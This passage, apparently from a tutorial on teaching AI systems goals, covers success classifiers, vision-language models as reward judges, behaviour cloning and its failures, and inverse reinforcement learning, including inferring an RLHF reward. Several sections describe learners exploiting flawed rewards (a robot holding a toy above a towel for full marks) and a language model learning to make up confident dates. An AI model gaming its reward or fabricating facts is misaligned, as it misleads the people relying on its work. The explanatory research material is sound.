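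I wouldn't rely on the individual percentages, because a policy that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed in every trial in about one set of ten in 18. The 0% for the mug may also partly reflect an unlucky training run, since using the robot's states as failures solved a simulated version of that task in all five runs. The fixed classifier did badly in simulation too, so its failure here is more convincing.

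Somebody has to stay near the robot and answer a question every two to five minutes. This is far less work than labelling tens of thousands of images, but Singh and colleagues still call the number of questions "non-trivial". The training also starts again for each new task.

### Predicting success directly

All the classifiers above produce a reward, which the robot must then learn to maximise. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, recursive classification of examples, works without a separate reward by directly learning how likely an action is to lead to success later.

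To make "later" precise, imagine that the evening could end after any step, with probability 1 − γ. Let V be the probability that the table is clear when it ends. Then

V(now) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · V(next)

where V(next) is an average over what might happen next. Take γ = 0.9. If the table is clear and will stay clear, V is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. One step earlier, with a single plate left to carry, it is 0.9, and a step before that it is 0.81. If the robot drops the last plate half the time and can't recover, V falls to 0.45, so a steadier grip is worth learning.

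The robot can't calculate this directly, because nobody has told it p(success | s). It trains a classifier C instead, defined so that C / (1 − C) equals V. For a success picture, the target is 1. For an ordinary step from the robot's experience, the target comes from the classifier's own output one step later:

target = γw / (1 + γw), where w = C(next) / (1 − C(next))

A table that is certain to stay clear should have V = 1, and so C = 0.5. Suppose clear tables are equally common in the success pictures and in the robot's experience. The pictures pull C towards 1 with a weight of 1 − γ = 0.1, and the ordinary steps pull it towards 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47 with a weight of 1 + γw = 1.9. The weighted average is exactly 0.5. A state one step before the clear table appears only in the robot's experience, so its C settles at about 0.47, which corresponds to V = 0.9. Over many updates, the effect of the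 pictures spreads back to states many steps from success.

Eysenbach and colleagues gave the method 200 success examples for each of seven simulated tasks that involved handling objects. It beat every earlier method they tried, including VICE, and was the only one to make progress on hammering a nail and picking objects from a bin. In those tasks, the method received exact positions rather than camera images. From images, it learned to clear an object off a table but struggled with harder tasks, and its probabilities were poorly calibrated even when its behaviour was good.

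The goal still amounts to a reward function. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in a small world their method is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of (1 − γ) · p(success | s). They also show that examples of success alone can't determine that probability, because it depends on how often the person was in each state overall.

In their illustration, a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Say 90 of her 100 success pictures show the high shelf and 10 show the low one, only because she finds the high one easier to reach. If the robot assumes she visits states as often as it does, and it spends 10% of its time at the high shelf and 90% at the low one, the high shelf will look (90/10) / (10/90) = 81 times as likely to count as success, even though she may think both are fine.

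Eysenbach and colleagues suggest planning for the worst case, so that the robot allows for whatever habits she might have. The robot then tries to reach many of the kinds of success she showed, including the difficult ones. This makes it less dependent on any one mislabelled picture, but it may also work hard to reach a shelf that nobody needs it to use.

### Vision-language models as judges

More recent work avoids collecting pictures for every task by using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Given an instruction such as "pull the drawer out" and a recording of the attempt, the model can judge whether the attempt succeeded. Researchers already use these judgements as rewards, but the models make errors that a robot can exploit. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave five out of five to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and two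 out of five to one that opened it. It also gave five to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it on the towel. On the *RoboReward* benchmark, GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, and a smaller model trained for the job was off by 0.67.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) measured the problem more broadly in *FailBench*, which tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but none got above 60% on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole.

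A model with 77% accuracy can give most of its rewards to failures when a robot is just starting to learn, because few of the robot's attempts succeed. Suppose the model is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, and the robot succeeds in 50 of its first 1,000 attempts. The model will accept about 39 of the successes and 219 of the failures, so 85% of the attempts it rewards are failures. If the mistakes were random, the robot could still learn, because a real success would earn a reward more often than a failure. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If holding the monkey above the towel reliably earns the full reward, the robot has no reason to put it down.

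Navasardyan and colleagues also found that when the evidence was ambiguous, the model whose reasoning they examined tended to say that the attempt had succeeded. A machine trained on such judgements could learn to exploit this error. More reasoning effort didn't fix it. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong.

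Their 13 models don't include the strongest ones of autumn 2026. Chen (2026) tested some of those in *RoboJev*, a preprint about a model that he trained on 52,598 recorded attempts. On new recordings from a familiar type of robot, RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, against 93.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a gap that could be due to chance. The comparison also favoured RoboJev, which got ten frames of each attempt, plus any final views from other cameras, while Astra got four frames.

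In laboratories and on robots that were new to it, RoboJev fell to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% that the same model scored without the extra robot training. Navasardyan and colleagues likewise found that the specialised detectors they could check did worse than the general models those detectors were built from. These models seem to have learned more from their training examples about particular robots and camera angles than about success in general. Chen didn't test using RoboJev's verdicts to train a robot, so even the 95.2% score doesn't show that they would be a safe reward.

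Chen's results also show that a picture of the outcome leaves out useful information. When RoboJev saw only the final frame, the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure in the new settings fell from 89% to 78%. Even with the whole recording, a person labelling 200 clips from public datasets couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them. Chen left those clips out of the accuracy figures, so RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on this set covers only the attempts that the labeller could judge.

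## Why not simply copy what people do?

A robot that maximises a learned score may earn it in ways nobody intended, such as throwing a tablecloth over the dishes. If the owner has recorded herself clearing the table, the robot could copy her actions instead of maximising a score. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, without inferring what the action was for.

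The owner first clears the table many times while sensors record each state and what she did in it. At five readings a second, ten minutes of clearing yields 3,000 pairs of states and actions. A designer then trains a network on those pairs, much as one would train it to label photographs, except that the labels are actions. The network gives each possible action a probability π(a | s), and training usually minimises the log loss

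L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over the N recorded pairs. If the owner picked up a plate and the network had given that action 90%, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum. If the network had given it 10%, the pair adds 2.30. Once trained, the robot repeatedly looks at the current state and does what the network predicts she would do.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) describe learning from demonstrations as the oldest and most popular way to train robots with machine learning. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models on large collections of human demonstrations.

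Language models also learn partly by imitation. For them, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains that after general training on text, developers often fine-tune a model on examples of a person following written instructions. This supervised stage comes before any learning from people's comparisons.

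### Why small slips add up

The network predicts well in states like the recorded ones, but once the robot is working, its own actions determine which states come next. If the owner never lets a plate tilt, no recording shows how to level one. A robot that tilts a plate slightly enters a state its training didn't cover, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Dean Pomerleau noticed this problem in 1988 with a network that steered a van. The human drivers stayed on the road, so their recordings didn't show how to get back onto it.

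Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose the imitator picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, the task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the imitator's expected total cost and J(π*) is the demonstrator's. One factor of T is there because the imitator has T chances to slip, and the other because a single slip can spoil all the steps that remain.

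Take a robot that errs once in 1,000 steps on a task of 100 steps. If it recovered immediately from every slip, it would waste 0.1 steps on average. If its first slip spoils that step and every later one, the expected waste is

Σ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 4.9

summing from t = 1 to 100. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the waste to 18.8, almost four times as much. The bound gives 10 and 40.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to train the robot on the states it actually reaches. The robot first learns from ordinary recordings. It then attempts the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each state it reaches, such as holding a tilted plate, with the action she would have taken there. The designer adds these labelled states to all the earlier data, retrains the network and repeats the process.

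This gives a better guarantee if mistakes are recoverable. Let ε now be the robot's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and suppose the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action with an extra loss of at most u. The robot's extra loss is then at most uTε. With u = 5 and the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.5 steps. But when a mistake can't be undone, as with a smashed plate, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the old one.

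Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Ordinary cloning didn't improve with more laps from the human driver, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert (a planning program) always jumped from further back and never showed how to get unstuck. With DAgger, Mario learned to free himself. However, DAgger requires an expert to stay available and a half-trained policy to be allowed to make mistakes, which is acceptable in a video game but not in traffic.

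Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that when a network is trained with the log loss, the imitator's shortfall in reward relative to the expert need only grow in proportion to the length of the task. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the network can represent her policy, and that one network handles every step. Under those assumptions, asking the expert for more labels can't improve the guarantee in general. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as the task got longer, after they scaled the rewards to make tasks of different lengths comparable.

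Simchowitz and colleagues reply that such proofs require the learner to match the expert's actions exactly. A learner can do this when the action is a word from a list, but not when it is the angle of a joint. For continuous actions, they prove that in some tasks any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially, whichever algorithm trained it. For example, an error of 1 mm that grows by 10% a step reaches 12 cm after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100.

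The imitator's own reactions make its slips compound. In the paper's constructed tasks, disturbances die out if the robot does nothing, but the robot can't tell from the demonstrations which of two systems it is controlling, and a correction that suits one destabilises the other. *Action chunking* helps because the policy chooses, say, eight actions at once and carries them out without looking again, which gives errors time to fade before it reacts to them. These tasks are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also had continuous actions, did no worse on longer tasks. How badly slips compound seems to depend a great deal on the task and on how varied the demonstrations are.

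### Copying the wrong cue

A system that copies people can also do worse when it has more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees only the view through the windscreen, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the driver's braking in the recordings. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. It has learned to rely on a cue that accompanies braking but doesn't cause it, a mistake known as *causal confusion*.

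This has happened in experiments. The paper reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. Networks given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than networks without it, but when they drove, they covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. A car's recent path reveals what the driver just did, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. If a driver repeats her last action 99% of the time, a network that always repeats it will be 99% accurate but will never pull away from a red light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

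More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the misleading cue is in all of them. Instead, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could run with any combination of its inputs switched off. They then searched for the right combination by letting the network act with different inputs switched off and comparing the scores, or by asking the expert about states where different combinations led to different actions.

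Current robots have a similar problem with instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model without any instructions and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. People who record demonstrations usually repeat the same task in the same scene, so the scene is enough to predict the task. If every recording of a dirty table comes with the instruction "clear the table", a robot may clear the table even when its owner asks it to set another place.

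The small gap shows only that the model could do the tasks almost as well without instructions; the instructed model may still have used them. On another set of tasks, where the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer could go with several instructions, the model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% for the model with them. So copying can teach a robot to follow instructions if the demonstrated actions can't be predicted from the scene alone. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations of that kind. They also changed the training objective to favour actions that carry information about the instruction beyond what the image provides, which raised success on the 24 tasks to 52.6%.

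### Copying movements or reading intentions

Young children seem to copy differently. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed five unfamiliar toys to 40 children aged 18 months, in four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete an action with each toy, such as pulling a small dumbbell apart. Another watched him try and fail three times. With the dumbbell, for example, his hand slipped off one end or the other. He didn't show by word or expression that he had failed. The other two groups were controls and saw neither the completed actions nor the failed attempts.

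The children who had seen only failed attempts pulled the dumbbell apart themselves, and they completed the actions about as often as children who had seen the actions completed. In a second experiment, children watched a mechanical device trace the same movements as the adult's hand, and they didn't go on to complete the action. A policy trained by behavioural cloning on the failed attempts would learn to let its hand slip. Psychologists have questioned whether the children read the adult's intention or merely noticed what the toys could do, since seeing a loop repeatedly drop beside a hook may suggest that it belongs on the hook.

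In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether infants take a demonstrator's circumstances into account. Their 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free for one group, while for the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself. A week later, nine of the 13 infants in the first group used their foreheads, compared with only three of the 14 in the second, as reported in Science News' *Infants emerge as picky imitators*. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the infants saw that the blanket explained the odd method and that they had no such reason to use it.

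The groups were small, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the result. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication whose researchers attributed the difference to distraction. But another experiment found the same pattern in 12-month-olds when a barrier, rather than a blanket, limited the adult's choice.

Whether or not the infants were making the distinction that Gergely's team proposed, a robot needs to make it. Suppose the owner carries plates one at a time because she is holding a baby in her other arm. A robot trained to copy her will also carry them one at a time, even with two free arms, unless the recordings also show her without the baby and the network has learned that the baby was the reason.

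### What a copier is unlikely to do

The same literalness can make copying the safer choice. Nobody in the recordings sweeps the dishes onto the floor or tips them into the bin, so a good copy gives those actions a probability near zero. The owner doesn't have to foresee or forbid them. Cloning also doesn't train the robot to seek a high score, so it doesn't reward such shortcuts.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this argument to very capable systems. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. An AI that did both would therefore imitate people extremely poorly, so training it to be indistinguishable from people pushes it away from doing so. They also reject six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous.

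*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) gives one reason not to simply copy people. People plan, so a network that imitates them well should learn something like their planning process, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the network learns to plan without that limit. The network could then competently pursue goals that its demonstrators never had.

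Cohen and Hutter are right that such a system would be a bad imitation. It is unclear whether training would reveal this in time, because the driving networks that best predicted what people did in the recordings drove worse on the road. However, the cloning errors in these experiments mostly look like blunders, such as a kart falling off its track, rather than parts of a competent plan. For a task that people already do well, in conditions like those in the recordings, copying seems the more cautious choice.

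### What copying can't do

A robot that copies its owner can outperform her in a limited way. If she puts the knives in the right drawer nine times out of ten, a robot that always takes her most common action will get it right every time. But it won't discover a better method that she never used. CeSIA points out that a system that detects more than the person it copies will learn to ignore the extra information, because using it would make the imitation less accurate.

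Copying also causes trouble when the demonstrator knows more than the system does. A person writing example answers for a language model may state a date from memory. If the model doesn't know the date, it can still learn that such answers contain confident dates, and so learn to make them up. In a related example from CeSIA, people rarely ask about things that are common sense to them, so a model that asks as rarely as they do never fills the gaps in its own knowledge.

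Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?* discusses a further objection to learning policies directly, which is that a goal and a model of the world often describe someone's behaviour more simply than a policy does. "Get the dishes clean and put them away" applies in every kitchen, while a table of actions for every state would need new entries for each kitchen. Christiano's own proposal, which is between copying and pursuing a goal, is to train the system to take whichever action its overseer would most approve of. Such a system could infer her goals when that helped it predict her approval, and depart from the inferred goals when it expected her to object. She still has to be able to tell which actions are good, and he suggests she use other AI systems to help her judge.

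A robot trained only to copy recordings of people using a working dishwasher will keep loading plates into it after it breaks. To switch to the sink, the robot needs to have clean plates as its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this kind of goal from the same recordings.

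## How is a goal computed from observed behaviour?

Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) start with a guess at the reward function. They then compute how somebody with that goal would behave, compare this with what the person did, adjust the guess, and repeat. The methods differ mainly in how they make the comparison and how they choose when several reward functions fit the behaviour.

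### A walker and two routes

A choice between two routes shows the calculation at its simplest. A woman walks to work along a street, which takes 15 minutes, or through a park, which takes 20, and she takes the park on 80% of days. Suppose she follows the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1, each minute costs her c, and the park is worth a bonus of b. Under that rule, the logarithm of the odds between two options equals the difference between their rewards, so

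b − 5c = ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39

One equation can't determine two unknowns. Perhaps she doesn't mind walking and likes the park a little (c = 0, b = 1.39), or she hates every extra minute and loves the park (c = 1, b = 6.39). Both pairs predict 80%, but their predictions differ for routes she hasn't been offered. If a diversion made the park route ten minutes longer than the street, the first pair predicts she would still take it 80% of the time, and the second predicts about 3%.

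Now the council opens a new gate, which cuts the park route to 16 minutes, and she takes it on 95% of days. This gives another equation:

b − c = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

Subtracting one from the other gives 4c ≈ 1.56, so c ≈ 0.39 per minute and b ≈ 3.33. The park is worth about 8.6 minutes of extra walking to her, and she would take the park route 36% of the time if it added ten minutes.

The 8.6 minutes is better supported than the 0.39 and the 3.33. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that choices alone reveal rewards only relative to how random the choices are. If she cared twice as much about everything and chose half as reliably, she would walk the same routes. A small sample also makes the estimates unstable. If the 95% came from 19 walks out of 20, one more trip along the street would have lowered c to 0.20 and made the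 park worth nearly 12 minutes.

### From single choices to plans

Clearing a table takes many actions, such as carrying a plate to the sink, but the reward function for the dinner table gives no reward until the table is clear. To judge whether an action fits a goal, the computer therefore has to work out the action's long-run value.

In 2000, Ng and Russell computed rewards from behaviour with a *linear programme*, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Given the person's policy and how the world responds to each action, the long-run value of any action is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The programme requires that in every state, the action the person took is worth at least as much as any other.

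A reward of zero everywhere meets that requirement, because then no action beats any other. So the programme also looks for the reward function that maximises the total margin by which her actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty for large rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this amounts to assuming in advance that few states carry any reward. That assumption suits a task with one clear goal, such as reaching a door, better than one in which many things matter a little.

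Abbeel and Ng found in 2004 that a robot could do the task as well as the demonstrator without recovering her reward function. Their method compares *feature totals*, the discounted sums of each feature over a trajectory. On the evening when the owner stacked the plates and then washed them, the totals were 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for a clear table, 0.81 for washed plates and 0 for binned leftovers. With weights of 2, 1 and −4, they give the return of 4.23 calculated earlier. A robot with the same three totals would earn the same return as the owner under any weights, including her true ones.

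To reach those totals, the algorithm looks for weights under which the owner scores higher than every policy the robot has tried so far. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats this until no weights make her score noticeably higher than all the policies on the list.

However, very different policies can have the same totals. If the owner washes up on half of all evenings, a robot that decides by coin toss each night will match her average, and so will one that washes up only in the first half of each month. Brian Ziebart and colleagues also objected to the margins used in this early work. Using a margin assumes that the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, but real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the person cared about.

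### Allowing for noise

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian IRL* (2007) replaced the margin with probabilities. The robot did this with two hypotheses when it watched its owner wash up and grew more confident that she likes clean plates. The computer can't list every reward function in a continuous range, so it samples them. It makes a small random change to the current reward function, solves the planning problem again, and is more likely to keep the change if the new version explains the behaviour better. The reward functions it collects show what the evidence has settled. For the walker before the new gate opened, they would form a long ridge along the line b = 1.39 + 5c.

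*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2008, keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the feature totals match. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that meet it, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond the data. When actions have certain results, that distribution is

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

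where τ is a trajectory, f(τ) is its list of feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and Z adds up the same exponential over every possible trajectory. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to whole trajectories. The computer chooses the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most likely, which means maximising the average log-likelihood

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ log P(τᵢ)

over the N recordings. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, turns out to be simple:

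∇L = average feature totals in the recordings − feature totals expected under θ

The walker took equal numbers of walks before and after the gate opened. She chose the park on 87.5% of them and walked for 17.5 minutes on average. With both weights at zero, the model predicts 50% and 16.5 minutes. Both predictions are too low, so the first step raises the weight on the park and also the weight on minutes, as if she enjoyed long walks. Later steps correct this. With a weight of 1.95 on the park and zero on minutes, the model predicts the right share of park walks but an average of 17.6 minutes, which is slightly too long, so the next step makes the weight on minutes negative. The adjustments stop at weights of 3.33 and −0.39, where the model's predictions match both observed averages.

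For longer tasks the computer can't list every trajectory, so it calculates the expected totals in two passes. A backward pass starts from the future and works out how good each state is, using

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in state s. A forward pass then follows the resulting policy from the start and works out how often it visits each state. The 2008 version had a flaw when actions have uncertain results, because it counted the world's randomness as part of the person's and so made her look too fond of risk. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in her choices.

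The two probabilistic methods can assign different probabilities to the same choice. Suppose the path through the park forks halfway, and the walker likes the street and both park paths equally. Ramachandran and Amir's rule compares the best continuation at each junction, so it gives the street 50% and each park path 25%. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Rawat and Rust call the first result a bias, but if the park paths differ only in which side of a pond they pass, 50% for the street is more plausible. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections that transport researchers have developed for overlapping routes.

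The economists' version of the rule replaces randomness with hidden reasons. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two versions still give identical policies when decisions unfold over time, provided their scales match. Longer recordings of behaviour therefore can't show which version is right.

### Problems too large to solve exactly

The computer must solve the planning problem again each time it adjusts the weights, and the computation required grows quickly with the size of the problem. A robot arm with six joints, each with ten possible positions, has a million states. If any state could lead to any other, then with five actions a single sweep of the standard calculation would take about five trillion steps. Real arms move only to nearby positions, so each sweep takes far fewer steps, but every extra measurement still multiplies the number of states by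 ten. The original form of maximum-entropy IRL also requires the exact probability of every change of state.

*Guided cost learning* (2016), by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, used a neural network for the reward instead of hand-chosen features. It also trained the robot's policy for only a few steps between reward updates, and corrected for the policy being only partly trained.

Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), from the same year, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's states and actions from the robot's, while the robot's policy learns to fool it. The best possible discriminator gives

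D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π measure how often the demonstrator and the robot take action a in state s. If the owner spends 6% of her time rinsing plates and the robot spends 2%, D is 0.75 for rinsing, and the robot earns more for doing it. GAIL needs no model of how the world works, only practice in it. But once the robot behaves exactly like the owner, D is 0.5 everywhere, and the discriminator no longer contains any information about what she wanted.

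*Adversarial IRL* (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, was designed to leave a usable reward function behind. Its discriminator has the same form as the one in VICE, with the learned score split into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h measures how promising a state is. Picking up a dirty plate may have no value in itself but bring the owner closer to a clear table, and separating g from h lets h account for that progress. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged "ant" that lost the use of two legs. The policy trained with GAIL failed completely, while the reward from AIRL was good enough to train a new crawling gait. AIRL is guaranteed to recover the reward only if the result of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. The walker's reward depends on what she does, so the split between g and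 h isn't unique.

### Helicopters, maps and serial fiction

Aerobatic flying, like driving, is easier to demonstrate than to describe with a list of weights. In 2007 Abbeel, Coates, Quigley and Ng got a real radio-controlled helicopter to fly four manoeuvres by itself: a forward flip, a sideways roll and two kinds of funnel, in which the helicopter circles sideways with its body steeply tilted. They used a pilot's flights to find both a reward function and a model of how the helicopter responds to its controls. They then used the model to optimise a controller for that reward function.

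The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers weigh time against things like hills, safety and scenery. Its recommended routes scored 16–24% better on the team's quality measure, which was based on agreement with the routes people took. Maps suit the method because the road network already gives the dynamics, meaning the result of each action. A left turn leads to a known road, but nobody has a comparable table of what happens when a robot grips a wet plate.

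If a reward function matches the routes people take, that is only limited evidence that it captures what they want. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward function can reproduce today's traffic and still poorly predict the effects of a new toll or a closed road. They found little evidence from real changes like these, or from applying a learned reward function to another network.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues applied AIRL to readers of serial fiction who decide after each episode whether to continue. To determine the reward, the team assumed that stopping is worth zero. Using the learned preferences, they predicted that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free would keep readers from giving up at a dull chapter.

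In all these cases, people supplied much of what the method needed. They chose the features or the data from which a network could learn them, provided the dynamics or a place to practise, and chose a model of how the person's goals lead to her actions. Mistakes in any of these carry over into the inferred reward. If a dog barks at the walker on the street and the features leave it out, for instance, her dislike of the dog becomes part of the park's bonus. And if the park gate is locked on a fifth of mornings and she takes the park whenever she can, she will also take it 80% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the gate will conclude that she only mildly prefers the park, even though she has never chosen the street over it.

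### Cheaper estimation and imperfect teachers

Some recent work avoids the repeated planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the person's actions, as behaviour cloning does. The logarithms of the classifier's probabilities are already a reward function that fits her behaviour. For the walker before the new gate opened, the rewards would be ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the park and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the street. These rewards reproduce her choices exactly but don't take walking time into account, so they can't predict what she will do when the park route gets shorter.

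The method then needs one outside fact, such as that doing nothing is worth zero. If the street is worth zero, the park is worth 1.39. In a task with many steps, the computer must also separate each action's immediate reward from the value of what follows, using a series of ordinary regressions. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learns only from the moments when the person took the reference action. In the paper's simulations with 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. These simulations used the correct outside fact. Rawat and Rust warn that with a wrong one, a model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still recover the wrong reward.

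Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many demonstrations IRL needs when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The error guaranteed by earlier work shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so cutting it to a tenth took 100 times as many. They proved that the mismatch between the learned behaviour and the person's shrinks as 1/n, down to the best that the chosen features allow, so ten times as many are enough. The squared error in the weights also shrinks as 1/n, so halving the error in the walker's penalty per minute still takes four times as many walks.

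Their bound also helps in choosing between IRL and behaviour cloning. It grows with the number of weights in the reward function, while the comparable bound for cloning grows with the number of parameters in the policy. IRL should therefore need fewer demonstrations when a short list of features captures the goal but the behaviour is complicated, as with driving across a city, and cloning should need fewer when the behaviour is simple and no reward built from the available features explains it. The paper is purely theoretical, and its comparison leaves out how much computing each method needs.

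All these methods have trouble when every demonstrator is bad at most of the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) explains that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. The paper's method starts with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator's results fall short of the best possible. It keeps only the reward functions that respect all the limits, then picks the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

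They tested this in a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. They scored the truly best policy under the recovered reward and measured how far it fell short of the maximum, so zero is ideal. With their method, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given shortcut.

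A second test used a small language model and five artificial demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools. On average, the recovered reward ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time. Maximum entropy did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Both tests suit the method because the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge and their combined knowledge covered the task. If all five had made the same mistake, their demonstrations couldn't have exposed it. The stated limits are also hard to obtain in practice. Where nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them by trial and error.

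### Reconstructing what a language model was trained to prefer

IRL can also be applied to non-human behaviour, such as a language model's. Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that get high scores from a second model fitted to human judgements. Someone who has only the finished model can't see those scores, but can try to infer from its behaviour what the training rewarded.

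Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tested this in a case where they knew the true reward. They trained several language models to be less toxic, using prompts that tend to draw out offensive text and a public toxicity classifier as the reward in place of human judges. They then paired each model's answers from before and after this training, counting the later answer as the preferred one. Each answer is a single choice, so inferring the reward doesn't require solving a planning problem or knowing the dynamics.

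The reward they fitted was a weighted sum

R(o) = θ·h(o)

where h(o) is the list of numbers by which a language model represents the answer o internally. Ordinary IRL treats all pairs alike. Patel and colleagues gave extra weight to what they call failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A separate set of weights, trained only on these pairs, had to separate the two answers by a wider margin. The training began with the obvious errors, moved on to subtler ones, and gradually reduced the extra emphasis so as not to fit noise.

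They report that the recovered rewards were closer to the toxicity classifier than those from ordinary IRL, and varied less from run to run. Retraining the original models with the recovered rewards also reduced toxicity more than using rewards from ordinary IRL, and nearly as much as using the classifier itself. The retraining is the more convincing test, because a reward based on the wrong pattern would probably have produced a model that was still toxic.

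Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that fewer reward functions fit the extra constraints, and conclude that the result is less ambiguous. But if a reward function ranks a pair correctly by even a tiny amount, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number makes it meet any margin without changing which answers it prefers. Unless something limits the size of the weights, the wider margin rules out little more than exact ties.

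Auditing a model from an outside developer would be harder. Patel and colleagues had the model from before the training and knew that the training targeted toxicity. A reward based on any other consistent difference between the earlier and later answers would also fit the data. If the later answers were shorter as well as politer, for example, the recovered reward might favour short answers, and an auditor without the original classifier would have nothing to check it against.

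## How do people's comparisons teach a goal?

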